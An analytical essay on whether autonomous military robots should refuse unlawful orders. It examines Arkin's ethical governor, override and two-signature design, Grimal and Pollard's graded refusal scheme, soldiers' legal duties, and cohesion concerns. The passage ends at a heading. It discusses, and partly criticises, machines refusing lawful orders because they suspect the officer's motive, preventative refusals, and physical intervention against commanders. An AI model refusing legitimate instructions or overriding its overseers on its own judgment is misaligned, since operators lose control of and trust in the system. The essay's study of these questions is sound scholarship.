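# Should Military Robots Be Able to Refuse Unlawful Orders, and Would Refusal Harm Squad Cohesion?

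## The dispute and its terms

Armed forces already use machines that steer, search and in a few cases fire without a person directing each action. Some roboticists and lawyers argue that these machines should refuse orders that break the laws of war, as soldiers must. Critics answer that humans should have final authority over the use of force. A separate objection is that if a machine refuses its squad's orders or reports what the squad does, the soldiers may stop trusting the machine and perhaps one another. Both disputes grew out of research for the US military between 2006 and 2009.

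### The house with children inside

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house that harbours insurgents. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls. It refuses the order because its programmers have instructed it to minimise civilian casualties. They took that instruction from the rules of engagement, a military's own directives on when and how its forces may use force.

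Lin and colleagues draw three questions from the case. Should people defer to the robot, which may have better information about the house, or to the officer, whose command is legitimate as far as she knows? If the robot refuses, who is responsible for the consequences, for example if the insurgents leave the house that night and kill a patrol? And if an armed force lets its robots refuse orders, will its soldiers claim wider grounds for refusing too? Lin and colleagues think this change could be for better or worse, and they stress that no military organisation can function unless its members follow legitimate orders. They do not explain how letting robots refuse would lead soldiers to do the same, but one possible way is that a soldier who hears why the robot held its fire also learns about the children, and can no longer plead ignorance if given the same order.

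The officer in this story gives the order because she lacks a fact that the robot has, not because she is a war criminal. Much of the conflict would disappear if the robot told her that fact. It would remain in the harder cases, where she hears about the children and still insists, doubts the sensor, or cannot be reached.

The rule is also imprecise, because "minimise" sets no numerical limit. Elsewhere in their report, Lin and colleagues ask whether such a rule forbids an attack when expected civilian deaths exceed combatant deaths, or exceed half that number, and whether it lets a force kill one high-ranking combatant at the cost of five civilians. They observe that a robot may need exact figures and that nobody has supplied them. So we cannot tell from the case as written whether the robot was right. It may have stopped an unlawful attack, or it may have made a false refusal (a machine's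 refusal of a lawful order).

### Where the dispute came from

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had started on the problem two years earlier. He told Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, that several events, including an invitation to the first international workshop on robot ethics, at San Remo, had made him feel some responsibility for his field's effect on the world. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years. The project was "a hard sell", he told Communications of the ACM, and the grant was far smaller than any the Defense Department had previously given him.

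Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the project's two aims. The first was to learn what soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the public thought about machines that use lethal force. Arkin's survey asked them, among other things, whether a robot should have a right to refuse. The second aim was to build an ethical code into a robot's controller. The main product of that work was the ethical governor, a software component that checks each lethal action against coded rules and blocks any that break the rules.

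In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, a magazine article from spring 2009, Arkin argues that robots should not be on the battlefield unless they keep to the same laws as human fighters. He concludes that a robot must have the right to refuse an unethical order and must be able to monitor and report on the conduct of military personnel. The right to refuse follows fairly directly, since a soldier under those laws must refuse some orders. The requirement to monitor and report follows less directly, because a robot could refuse to attack a house without recording who gave the order, and another could film everything its squad does while obeying every instruction.

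Arkin wanted the reports partly because fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in a survey of US troops in Iraq said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites this survey, by the Army Surgeon General's office, and suggests that the mere presence of an impartial observer might reduce violations.

Arkin's 2009 article lists eleven objections that critics raise to armed autonomous robots, with refusal and squad cohesion as separate items. He explains the effect on squad cohesion by saying that human fighters may not accept robots that monitor their performance. He glosses "a robot refusing an order" as the question of whether ultimate authority should rest with humans. For lack of space, he does not answer either objection in detail there. Lin and colleagues also separate the two, placing refusal among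 the legal challenges and squad cohesion among the human–robot challenges. They trace the cohesion problem to a robot that records and reports. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a shorter published version, also keeps the two separate. This agreement with Arkin carries less weight because the three men credit him for discussions of many of the issues they list.

Arkin later changed the wording of the objection. *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility* (2011) describes it as the military's possible reluctance to give robots a right to refuse. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) uses the same wording and again lists squad cohesion separately. Whether humans ought to keep the last word, as in the earlier wording, is a question of law and ethics, but the later wording is a prediction about institutions, which could come true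 even if every argument for refusal were sound.

### What the words mean

An order is an instruction that a superior gives to a subordinate who has a duty to carry it out. The word is partly a metaphor when applied to a machine, because a robot owes nobody a duty and no court-martial can try it. Arkin says that these systems have no moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility for their use, as with any other weapon.

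The same doubt applies to the word "refuse". Machine refusal means that a system declines to carry out an instruction because it conflicts with a rule people have given the system; a jammed gun or a lost radio link does not count. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) is the fullest legal treatment among these works. They acknowledge the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy's objection that disobeying an unlawful order requires agency and reasoning with some nuance. If she is right, a machine that holds its fire is not doing what a conscientious soldier does. That difference would matter a good deal to a lawyer but less to the squad, who see a robot that will not shoot.

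The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern conduct in armed conflict. Grimal and Pollard note that they limit the effects of war but do not forbid war itself. Rules of engagement are often stricter. A government may forbid its troops to fire on a building that the laws of war would let them attack, because it fears the political consequences or wants to keep the population's goodwill. An order can therefore satisfy the laws of war and still break the rules of engagement. Lin and colleagues call conduct unlawful if it violates either body of rules, which is convenient but obscures a choice designers have to make. The robot at the house acts on a rule of engagement, which a commander with the right authority can usually change, but she cannot change the laws of war.

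Grimal and Pollard list several possible grounds on which a machine might refuse. The narrowest is a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The others are any other breach of the laws of war, a breach of national rules of engagement, and orders that seem immoral or unethical. Their own proposal goes further. The machine would look for human flaws behind a command, such as revenge or self-preservation, and reject the command if it found human error, even if the command complied with the laws of war. People who agree that "robots should be able to refuse" may therefore mean very different things. The order to attack the house is not manifestly unlawful, because the officer does not know that the children are there.

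An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Engineers who call a machine autonomous do not mean that it has free will or moral agency, as philosophers would. Arkin defines autonomy as the ability to pick out and engage a target without further human intervention after someone has assigned the task. Lin and colleagues define it more broadly, as the capacity to operate without external control for extended periods in at least some areas, which includes unarmed machines. The broader definition is useful here because an unarmed machine that carries supplies and a camera can still report on the squad, even though it has no shot to refuse. Among armed systems, Lin and colleagues mention the Phalanx, a US Navy gun system for defence against incoming missiles, which appears to make attack decisions without human approval.

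A squad is a small group, roughly eight to thirteen soldiers, that fights together under one leader. Researchers distinguish two forms of squad cohesion: task cohesion, a shared commitment to a goal that needs joint effort, and social cohesion, the liking and emotional closeness among members. A squad can have one without the other, since soldiers who dislike each other may still work well together, and close friends may agree to put less effort into the mission. Lin and colleagues don't separate the two when they describe soldiers as a "band of brothers" who need strong trust and support, but it matters which one a refusing or reporting machine would harm.

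### Between obeying and refusing

A designer can give a military robot several possible responses to an unlawful order, although the term "right to refuse" suggests only two, obeying and refusing. Each response leaves a different amount of the decision with the commander.

| Response | What the robot does at the house | Who settles whether the attack happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | Holds fire until the commander repeats the order | The commander |
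| Warn | Tells her about the children, then attacks unless she withdraws the order | The commander |
| Delay | Waits for a fixed time, or until the children leave | The commander, if the opportunity lasts |
| Refuse | Does not attack, but remains available for other tasks | The machine for its own weapon; she may still send soldiers or aircraft |
| Refuse and report | Does not attack, and sends a record of the order to a superior or a lawyer | As for refusal, but she now expects someone to review her conduct |
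| Physically intervene | Blocks the line of fire or disables another weapon | The machine, for everything within its reach |

The boundaries between these responses are not firm. A ten-minute delay amounts to a refusal if the target is a moving vehicle, though it matters little if the target is a house under siege. Asking for confirmation helps only if the commander learns why the machine is asking; otherwise she will probably just repeat the order. A silent refusal may protect nobody, because a commander who does not know there are children in the house can call in artillery instead. Telling her may do more to protect the people inside than refusing does.

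Arkin's own design combines several of these responses. When the governor intervenes, according to Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, it must notify the planning software, so that the system can look for another way to do the task, and advise the operator of the possible violation. Arkin described to Communications of the ACM what happens if the operator insists. The system explains why it will not engage, two people must sign off before it uses the weapon, and a message goes to military lawyers for later review. The sign-off is an override, a human decision that makes the system act despite its refusal. (An override can also stop a system that is ready to act; Arkin compares that version to a big red button.)

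A refusal of this sort is closer to a demand for a second signature than to a soldier's refusal, which weakens much of the complaint that machines would usurp human authority. But the same two signatures that correct a mistaken refusal can also authorize a massacre, and both Arkin and Lin and colleagues list the misuse of overrides as a separate worry. The message to the lawyers is meant to deter that misuse. In this design, it also means that the robot reports on its own side when its refusal is overridden, so a squad that fears informers would have a grievance even though humans made the final decision.

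Physical intervention is the least explored of the six. Grimal and Pollard come closest to it, since they want machines to overturn erroneous orders as well as decline them. They compare this to the anti-stall mechanism that takes over from an aircraft's pilot.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

Whether a machine may refuse an unlawful order is a question of law and morals that no experiment will settle. The relevant evidence is what treaties, military manuals and courts require of soldiers, and the arguments for and against extending those requirements to a machine, which cannot be punished.

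Whether a machine can refuse reliably is an engineering question, and the evidence consists of published designs, tests in simulation and the record of machines already in service. Arkin sets the same standard as Lin and colleagues, that robots should behave better than human soldiers but need not be perfect. A robot that refused every order would never commit a war crime but would be useless to an army, so tests of refusal must measure both how many unlawful orders the robot catches and how many lawful ones it wrongly blocks. Arkin partly allows for this by asking for better compliance "without mission performance erosion". As late as 2013, however, he called his own work baby steps and had tested the prototype only in simulation.

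Psychology and sociology can help assess how a robot's refusal would affect the people beside it. Studies of soldiers can show what cohesion does for a unit and how its members treat a human who disobeys or informs. Researchers can survey people about whether they would accept a robot that refuses, and can test their reactions to one in experiments, though usually in conditions unlike combat. Pilots, drivers and wearers of body cameras already have experience with devices that override or record their users. All of this is indirect evidence about a squad under fire, and it bears on refusal and on reporting to different degrees. The 2008 report by Lin and colleagues contains very little of it. They wrote that recording could erode trust but cited no study for the claim, and they had no autonomous squad member to observe.

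## Legal texts: when a soldier must refuse, and whether the rule fits a machine

Soldiers have two duties that can conflict: to obey lawful orders and to disobey manifestly unlawful ones. The second duty is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, stated it as Rule 154 of its 2005 study of customary law: "Every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order." Under Rule 155, subordinates who commit a crime on orders are still responsible if they knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful.

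Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, provides a narrow defence for people who commit a crime under orders. They remain responsible unless three conditions are all met: they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

International law gives less protection to soldiers who refuse. A draft of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, would have barred states from punishing anyone who refused an order to commit a grave breach of those treaties. Grimal and Pollard recount that the clause failed to win the required two-thirds majority. Soldiers who refuse therefore depend mostly on their own country's laws and judges.

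### Why the illegality must be manifest

In *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, a study of military law, Sergio (2026) counts the power to give orders and the duty to obey them among the rules that make armed forces efficient. Grimal and Pollard add that it would be unfair to expect soldiers to conduct a full legal assessment of every order, since most are not lawyers and cannot do so. The law therefore presumes that they know only the most obvious crimes.

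The threshold also determines who bears the risk of a mistake.

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Disobedience, punishable in the United Kingdom by up to ten years in prison |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Usually a defence, if the soldier did not know | No disobedience of a lawful command, provided a court later agrees that the order was unlawful |
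| Manifestly unlawful | Criminal responsibility | The soldier has done their duty |

In the middle row, soldiers are fairly safe if they obey and take a risk if they refuse, so a soldier in doubt has good reason to obey. Australian law makes the choice a little easier. Walker-Munro writes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that Australian soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal and falls within the superior's professional competence. If the order is ambiguous, they must ask what it means, and if nobody can tell them, they must act within the laws of war. A teaching text from the ICRC is stricter and requires soldiers to refuse any command they believe to be unlawful, though it concedes that this is much easier to state than to do.

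These reasons for the threshold apply poorly to a machine, which doesn't fear prison and could in principle store all the laws of war in memory. "Manifestly" also becomes ambiguous, because it refers to what an ordinary person would see. In Lin and colleagues' example, the robot outside the house detects children through the walls, but the officer does not. A designer who copies the soldier's rule into that robot has to decide whether the illegality must be obvious to someone who knows what the robot knows or to someone who knows only what the officer knows. The robot may have to refuse under the first reading, but it attacks under the second.

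### How states draw the line

Grimal and Pollard sort nine states into three groups, from the narrowest grounds for refusal to the widest.

| Group | States | What soldiers must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | United States, United Kingdom, Philippines | Whether the order is lawful |
| Central | Australia, Canada, France, Republic of the Congo | Whether it breaks the customs of war or treaties; in Canada, whether it would shock the conscience of any right-thinking person |
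| Wide | Germany, Democratic Republic of the Congo | In Germany, also human dignity, whether the order is of use to the service, and whether anyone could reasonably expect the soldier to carry it out; in the DRC, also human rights, public freedoms and morality |

The grouping is rough. Grimal and Pollard put Canada in the wide group in their discussion but in the central group in their chart. Several of the documents are also old. The American ones they quote on refusal date from 1976 and 1984, and the French regulations date from 1975.

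A bigger difficulty is that the scheme combines two separate questions, how obvious the illegality must be and which standards count. The British text forbids soldiers to obey unlawful commands and omits the word "manifestly", so on the first question it is broader than the Congolese text, which includes it. The scheme classes the British text as narrow only because it refers only to law. Anyone programming a machine would have to answer both questions. Grimal and Pollard expect national differences to carry over into the code, in which case two allied robots could respond differently to the same order.

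### Two officers and the Iraq war

First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq with the US Army in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal, which would make any order he received there illegal too. American military courts treat a decision to wage war as a political question and do not accept that the duty to disobey extends to it, so Watada could not present the defence he wanted. He avoided a charge of insubordination but left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge, the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive.

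A German major refused to work on a NATO information technology project because it might support the same war. The Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005. It found the legality of the war open to question and held that the freedom of conscience in Germany's constitution protected his refusal and allowed him to ask for other work. The court explained that soldiers owe "thinking" rather than unconditional obedience.

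Grimal and Pollard use the two cases to show how much the narrow and wide approaches differ. The cases are less useful for judging conduct in battle, since both officers objected to the war as a whole and neither had been ordered to attack civilians. In the major's case, the court also only allowed him to follow his conscience and did not hold that every German officer had to refuse the same work, whereas Rule 154 imposes a duty to refuse.

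That permission is hard to extend to a machine. Grimal and Pollard list three main reasons for refusing an order: to prevent a wrong, to exercise one's conscience, and to avoid harm to oneself. They think only the first applies to a machine. If so, a German robot could not refuse on grounds of conscience, as the major did. It would also not feel some of the pressures that make soldiers hesitate to refuse, such as fear of a court martial or of looking like a coward.

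### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a 90-second video urging American troops not to obey unlawful orders. The group, which included Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, did not identify any particular order. In *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*, Cole (2026) reports for CNN that the video appeared while military officials and allied governments were questioning the legality of US strikes on suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

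President Trump accused the group of "sedition at the highest level" and suggested that they should be executed, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. In a post quoted in Comic Sands' *Mark Kelly Speaks Out In Blistering Video*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that encouraging troops to ignore their commanders' orders undermined "good order and discipline" and put them in danger by sowing doubt. On 5 January 2026 the Pentagon censured Kelly, the only one of the six whom Hegseth considered still subject to military jurisdiction, and moved to reduce his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued. Federal prosecutors tried to indict the lawmakers, but a grand jury refused.

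In February Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. Bowden reports in *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s plan to punish Mark Kelly* that Leon noted no court had ever extended the limits on serving soldiers' speech to people who had left active service. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 7 May two of the three judges were openly sceptical of its case. Both observed that the military academies teach the same point Kelly had made. In mid-September RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) described the case as still active, with Leon's injunction in force.

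The litigation concerns a retired officer's freedom of speech, so it won't settle when a serving soldier may refuse. In his published objection, Hegseth criticized the reminder's effect on troops but did not deny that the duty exists. His concern is close to Lin and colleagues' worry that robots which refuse might lead soldiers to claim wider grounds for refusing. It has some basis, because the lawmakers told troops that nobody has to carry out orders that violate the law without mentioning how obvious the violation must be. A soldier who relied on that in a doubtful case could be court-martialed. But the army teaches the rule to its cadets, so it can hardly treat the rule itself as a threat to discipline.

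The episode gives some support to Arkin's later prediction that armed forces will be reluctant to let robots refuse orders. A defence secretary who tries to demote a retired captain for stating the rule seems unlikely to buy machines that enforce it. But this was one dispute under one administration, and it involved people rather than robots.

### The duty to take precautions

Grimal and Pollard base their case for machine refusal on a second rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must hold back if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances,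 including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC regards these duties as customary law, which would bind the United States too.

Grimal and Pollard argue that if an army has a machine that can check a target better than its officers can, using it will sometimes be a feasible precaution, and the commander must then use it. They add that a machine able to make such a check must also be able to refuse to attack, much as a team on the ground may call off an attack when the scene differs from the plan.

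The first part of the argument is plausible, within limits that its proponents acknowledge. A commander does not have to use a particular weapon just because it would cause less damage, since she may be saving it for a more crowded area or need it elsewhere. American and Australian doctrine gives commanders considerable room for such choices, while German doctrine requires them to verify every target and choose the means that minimise harm.

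The last step is weaker. Article 57 requires the commander to find out what she feasibly can and to act on it. A machine that told her about the children would help her do that, and she would then have to call off the attack if the expected harm was excessive. To show that the machine should also be able to stop her, Grimal and Pollard would need to show that commanders ignore warnings often enough to justify the risk of false refusals, and they can't show that from Article 57.

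### Robot rules of engagement

Their proposal, which they call robot rules of engagement, draws on all three national approaches. They consider the American approach too lenient because it gives the wider mission too much weight relative to civilian harm. They find the German approach too strict because it would stop a soldier with one smart grenade and one ordinary grenade from saving the smart one for a crowded street. They also doubt that anyone can turn human dignity into code.

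The machine that does the checking can block force but cannot decide to use force on its own. Grimal and Pollard divide its work among separate programs, each with one task:

1. The first program authenticates the order, to make sure that it comes from someone entitled to give it.
2. Three programs then test the attack against the laws of war and keep testing as conditions change. They ask whether the target is military, whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions.
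3. A further program compares the order with other treaties, human rights law and national rules of engagement. It also looks for signs of revenge, self-preservation or an intention to commit a war crime.
4. If a check fails, the machine refuses in one of three ways. In a passive refusal it tells the order-giver what it has found and lets them issue a similar order. In an active refusal it rejects the order at once but will still accept similar ones. In a preventative refusal it also blocks similar orders in future.
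5. If the order passes every check, the machine lets it proceed or runs the checks again until the task is complete.

Passive refusal is close to a warning, while preventative refusal takes the decision away from the commander while the block lasts. Much of the disagreement about human authority therefore depends on which of the three kinds of refusal a state installs.

The published flow chart also misstates the proportionality test. It has the machine refuse when the value of the target is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, whereas the law requires an attacker to hold back when the civilian harm is excessive in relation to that advantage. Grimal and Pollard state the test correctly elsewhere. A lawyer would easily correct the chart, but a program that followed it literally might refuse proportionate attacks.

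They test the rules on four scenarios. The first is an anti-personnel mine, which detonates when enough weight presses on it. It has no means of assessing its victim, so it cannot refuse.

In the second, a fighter pilot decides to fire at an enemy aircraft. The checking system may have information the pilot lacks, such as that debris would fall on friendly troops or that civilians are at risk, and would then refuse passively or actively. Because a dogfight moves so fast, the system might skip the wider check of treaties and rules of engagement. Grimal and Pollard accept that the pilot may face slightly more danger. They suggest that such a system might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, by detecting its identification signal. That is possible, but it assumes the system would have read the signal correctly in conditions where the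 ship failed to.

In the third scenario, a computer in a command centre orders a humanoid robot to secure a block of buildings and obtain information there "by any means necessary". The robot should ask what the phrase means. If it gets no answer, it should read the order as limited to lawful means, and it must refuse to torture. Grimal and Pollard then ask what happens if a government's own manuals permit the abuse, and recall how the George W. Bush administration tried to narrow the definition of torture. They answer that the machine must rank treaties above manuals.

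This is legally sound, but a government that rewrites its manual can also rewrite the robot's software. A soldier who learned the rule against torture at an academy still knows it after the manual changes. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that each state would adapt the test to its own practice, and that some may want machines that ensure people follow orders.

In the last scenario, a president orders a nuclear strike, the order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. One crew might refuse while another launches, and nobody could recall the missiles. Grimal and Pollard would therefore put a check as high in the chain of command as possible, perhaps in the briefcase from which an American president authorises a launch. A machine built on the American approach would allow the strike if it was proportionate and reasonable,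 while one built on the German approach would almost always stop it. Under Grimal and Pollard's own rules, the machine would intervene if other weapons could achieve a similar result.

For this scenario they recommend passive refusal, in which the machine warns the commander, who may override it. They doubt that states would accept anything stronger, and they want strategic decisions to remain with humans. This is probably realistic, but it gives the machine the least power to stop an unlawful order in the case where obeying one would kill the most people.

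### Refusing a lawful order because of its motive

The most contestable part of the proposal is that the machine would reject even a lawful order if it detected revenge or self-preservation behind it. The rules Grimal and Pollard quote on attacks give little support for this. Article 57 is about the target, the expected harm and the available alternatives, and an officer's hatred of the enemy changes none of them. If two officers ordered the same strike on the same ammunition depot, and one of them had lost a brother the day before, the machine would refuse the grieving officer and obey the other, even though the strike would be equally lawful and equally dangerous to nearby civilians. This would be a false refusal by design. The grieving officer's deputy could presumably then give the same order, and the machine would carry it out.

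It would be even stranger for a machine to refuse an order because the person giving it wants to survive. A squad leader whose position is about to fall will order the machine to fire partly because she wants to live. If the attackers are lawful targets, the machine has no legal reason to refuse her, and refusing would leave the squad to die.

An order's purpose does affect whether it is binding. Walker-Munro gives the example of an officer who orders a subordinate to walk his wife's poodle. The subordinate may ignore that order. German soldiers need not carry out an order that is of no use to the service. An order that served only a private grudge might not be binding for the same reason, but an attack on a real military target has a military use even if the officer who orders it holds a grudge.

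A better argument for Grimal and Pollard is that estimates of civilian harm and military advantage are imprecise, so an angry or frightened officer may skew them without noticing. They also suggest that an order which is legal but departs from the rules of engagement may be a sign of revenge. In that case, the departure is already a reason to stop, so the machine doesn't need to guess at anyone's feelings. If there is no departure, suspicion of the motive could justify asking a second officer to review the estimates, but not rejecting an attack that passes that review.

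### Who answers for the refusal

Rules 154 and 155 and Article 33 concern people. They depend on what someone knew or should have known, and a court can punish a person who gets it wrong. Grimal and Pollard ask whether a machine that wrongly disobeys should face consequences for insubordination. They concede that the simple answer is to reprogram it, and that losing leave or pay would hardly motivate it. They still leave open the possibility of a sliding scale of discipline, up to mutiny and treason, but don't explain what it would involve.

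The threat of punishment gives soldiers a reason to resist a criminal order when a superior, and perhaps the whole squad, is pressing them to obey. A machine doesn't need that reason, because its designers decide in advance which orders it will carry out. Being unable to punish a robot therefore doesn't prevent them from building one that refuses. Its refusal is a safety feature, like the catch on a rifle, and people are responsible for whether it works.

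Walker-Munro keeps the legal duty with soldiers, concluding that they must disobey unlawful orders that involve autonomous systems. They need to learn how the system interprets information, check its output against other sources where they can, and never leave a decision to it alone. An officer who sends out a robot she knows confuses farmers with fighters has failed in her own duty to take precautions.

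Command responsibility fits robots less naturally. Under Rule 153, as the ICRC summarises it, commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or had reason to know that subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take all reasonable measures in their power to stop them. That presupposes a subordinate who can commit a crime. If the robot cannot, prosecutors would have to look at the decisions of the commander or of the people who designed and approved the machine. None of these rules specifies how far a programmer is responsible if the robot fails to refuse an unlawful order, or if it mistakenly refuses a lawful one and lets insurgents escape and kill a patrol.

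A refusing machine would also change the legal position of the soldiers around it, apart from the moral claim that it takes away their legal agency. When it explains its refusal, they can lose a plea of ignorance, as at the house with the children, but its silence is more worrying. Soldiers used to a machine that objects to unlawful orders may take its silence as proof that an order is lawful, and argue at trial that they could not reasonably have known otherwise. Walker-Munro warns that a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance, but a court might well have some sympathy with a private who trusted it.

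## Design studies: how a machine that refuses would work

Arkin's team at Georgia Tech programmed a prototype of the ethical governor and reported on it in 2009, twelve years before Grimal and Pollard described their chain of checking programs. In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University demonstrated a different approach on a small unarmed robot. Both were research prototypes, not military equipment, but they are useful because a programmer has to settle details that a legal argument can leave open.

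### What the governor checks

Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's next action and the hardware that carries it out, so every lethal action has to pass through it. It is named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits.

The control software sends the governor a proposed action, such as firing a missile at a convoy. The sensors label each possible target, for example as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and assign a number for the certainty of each label. A database holds the rules, and a military information network can add intelligence from elsewhere. Before the mission, planners set a minimum certainty for each kind of target.

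Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. Programmers write it in ordinary words for the operator to read and in formal logic for the machine to apply. They store the laws of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without permission from two people, and the mission's rules of engagement in a short-term memory.

The governor lets the robot fire only if all of these conditions hold:

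1. The target's label is certain enough.
2. No active prohibition applies.
3. At least one active obligation applies.
4. The robot has a weapon, and a point from which to release it, that keep the expected civilian harm within the limit for that target.

If any condition fails, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission. When the label is too uncertain, the robot could first move to get a better view. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the system reclassifies it as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take a prisoner. When a rule blocks an attack, the system reports that rule to the operator and the planning software.

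One of the prototype's rules forbids attacks on cultural property, including religious buildings and historic monuments. The coded version applies whenever an identified target is near a cultural landmark, so it would also block an attack on an enemy gun parked beside a museum, which the written rule does not mention. Shortcuts like this one in translating rules into logic would cause false refusals even in a machine with perfect sensors.

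### Why the robot needs an obligation to fire

Under the third condition, the governor permits an attack only if the mission's rules require it, even if the attack breaks no rule. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend this in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* as a way to keep people responsible. If a robot fires on an enemy convoy, for example, investigators can trace the shot to the person who wrote the instruction to engage convoys and the operator who accepted it before launch. The condition also makes holding fire the default, so the robot does nothing in a situation that nobody foresaw, because no obligation applies.

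Arkin and colleagues give "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a robot should refuse an unethical order. But the governor examines actions that the robot's own software proposes, not orders as such. A commander's wishes reach it mainly as obligations, which the prohibitions outrank. If the officer in Lin and colleagues' example entered the attack on the house as an obligation, the governor would block it only if a prohibition or the limit on civilian harm covered the children. Whether she knew about them would make no difference. The governor compares the coded rules only with information from its sensors and other sources, so Arkin's design avoids having to decide to whom an order's illegality must be obvious.

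### Weighing civilian harm

Lin and colleagues complained that nobody had supplied figures for how many civilian deaths a target could justify. Arkin's team supplied some, though it called them purely hypothetical. The prototype rates a target's military importance from 1 to 5. Level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage.

The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers every release point that would work, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest expected destruction. If the expected destruction is still over the limit, it tries a less effective weapon. If no available weapon meets the constraints, it refuses to fire.

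At level 5 the table allows even the highest category of damage, so whoever sets the rating can disable most of this check without changing the rules. A separate prohibition would still stop the robot from bombing a hospital. The search also ends at the first weapon that meets the limit, even if a weaker one would spare more civilians.

This second weakness matters in one of the team's two published demonstrations. A simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejects release points from which a bomb would damage either building. It then finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and permits the attack.

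In the made-up weapon data, the bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. The missile was 20% effective and endangered them within 20 feet, so it might well have spared the taxi. A commander could defend choosing the bomb because the missile would usually fail. But Article 57 requires her to consider the alternative, and the governor never got as far as evaluating the missile.

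In the other demonstration, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. This resembles a real case the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

In both simulations, the drone had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin's team called accurate identification "despite the fog of war" a major assumption and argued it would eventually be possible. The simulations therefore showed that the governor could apply its rules to correct information. They did not measure how many unlawful attacks it would miss or how many lawful ones it would block.

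### The responsibility advisor

Before sending the robot on a mission, the operator uses a second component, the responsibility advisor. They enter their name, military identity number and the date of their last training, then choose a mission that a commander has approved. They read each obligation to use force, along with news reports of similar cases, and accept the obligation. They also accept any prohibition that has changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to take responsibility.

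During the mission, the advisor manages overrides. If the operator wants to attack despite a refusal, the advisor displays every rule that the attack would break, with the reason and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can ask for the text of the law and must tick off each violation. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations. Arkin and colleagues wanted the resulting notice to go to "International Authorities" as well as to the military's own lawyers, but few governments seem likely to agree to that. A single operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading anything.

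Once two people have overridden a refusal, the robot counts as an extension of the soldiers who control it, and those soldiers accept all responsibility for what it does. Arkin and colleagues justify the override by citing Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, who discusses leaders overriding the laws of war when they face an imminent catastrophe. Arkin and colleagues still advise against using the override, and suggest that designers might leave it out so that the machine "can only err on the side of not firing".

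That justification covers an officer who knowingly breaks the law in an emergency. A more ordinary use of an override is to correct the machine's mistakes. Suppose an officer can see that a building marked as a hospital is an abandoned warehouse. She isn't violating anything, but the advisor would still make her accept a violation and report her to the lawyers. Without the override, though, she couldn't correct the mistake.

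The override logic also looks risky. The software uses an exclusive-or function, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator overrides the governor to stop a shot just as the governor itself withdraws permission, the two decisions cancel out and the weapon can fire. The two-signature requirement might prevent this, but separate "fire" and "stop" commands would be safer.

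Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter pose as a new user. One of the two missions came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two. Someone then told the pilot to kill the third, who was wounded. This is the closest the project came to a real unlawful order, but the test showed only that the advisor displayed the right rules before the mission. No one gave the order during the test to see whether it would be refused. Arkin and colleagues wrote that further experiments would examine whether people who received such advice obeyed the law more closely.

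### Checking who gives the instruction

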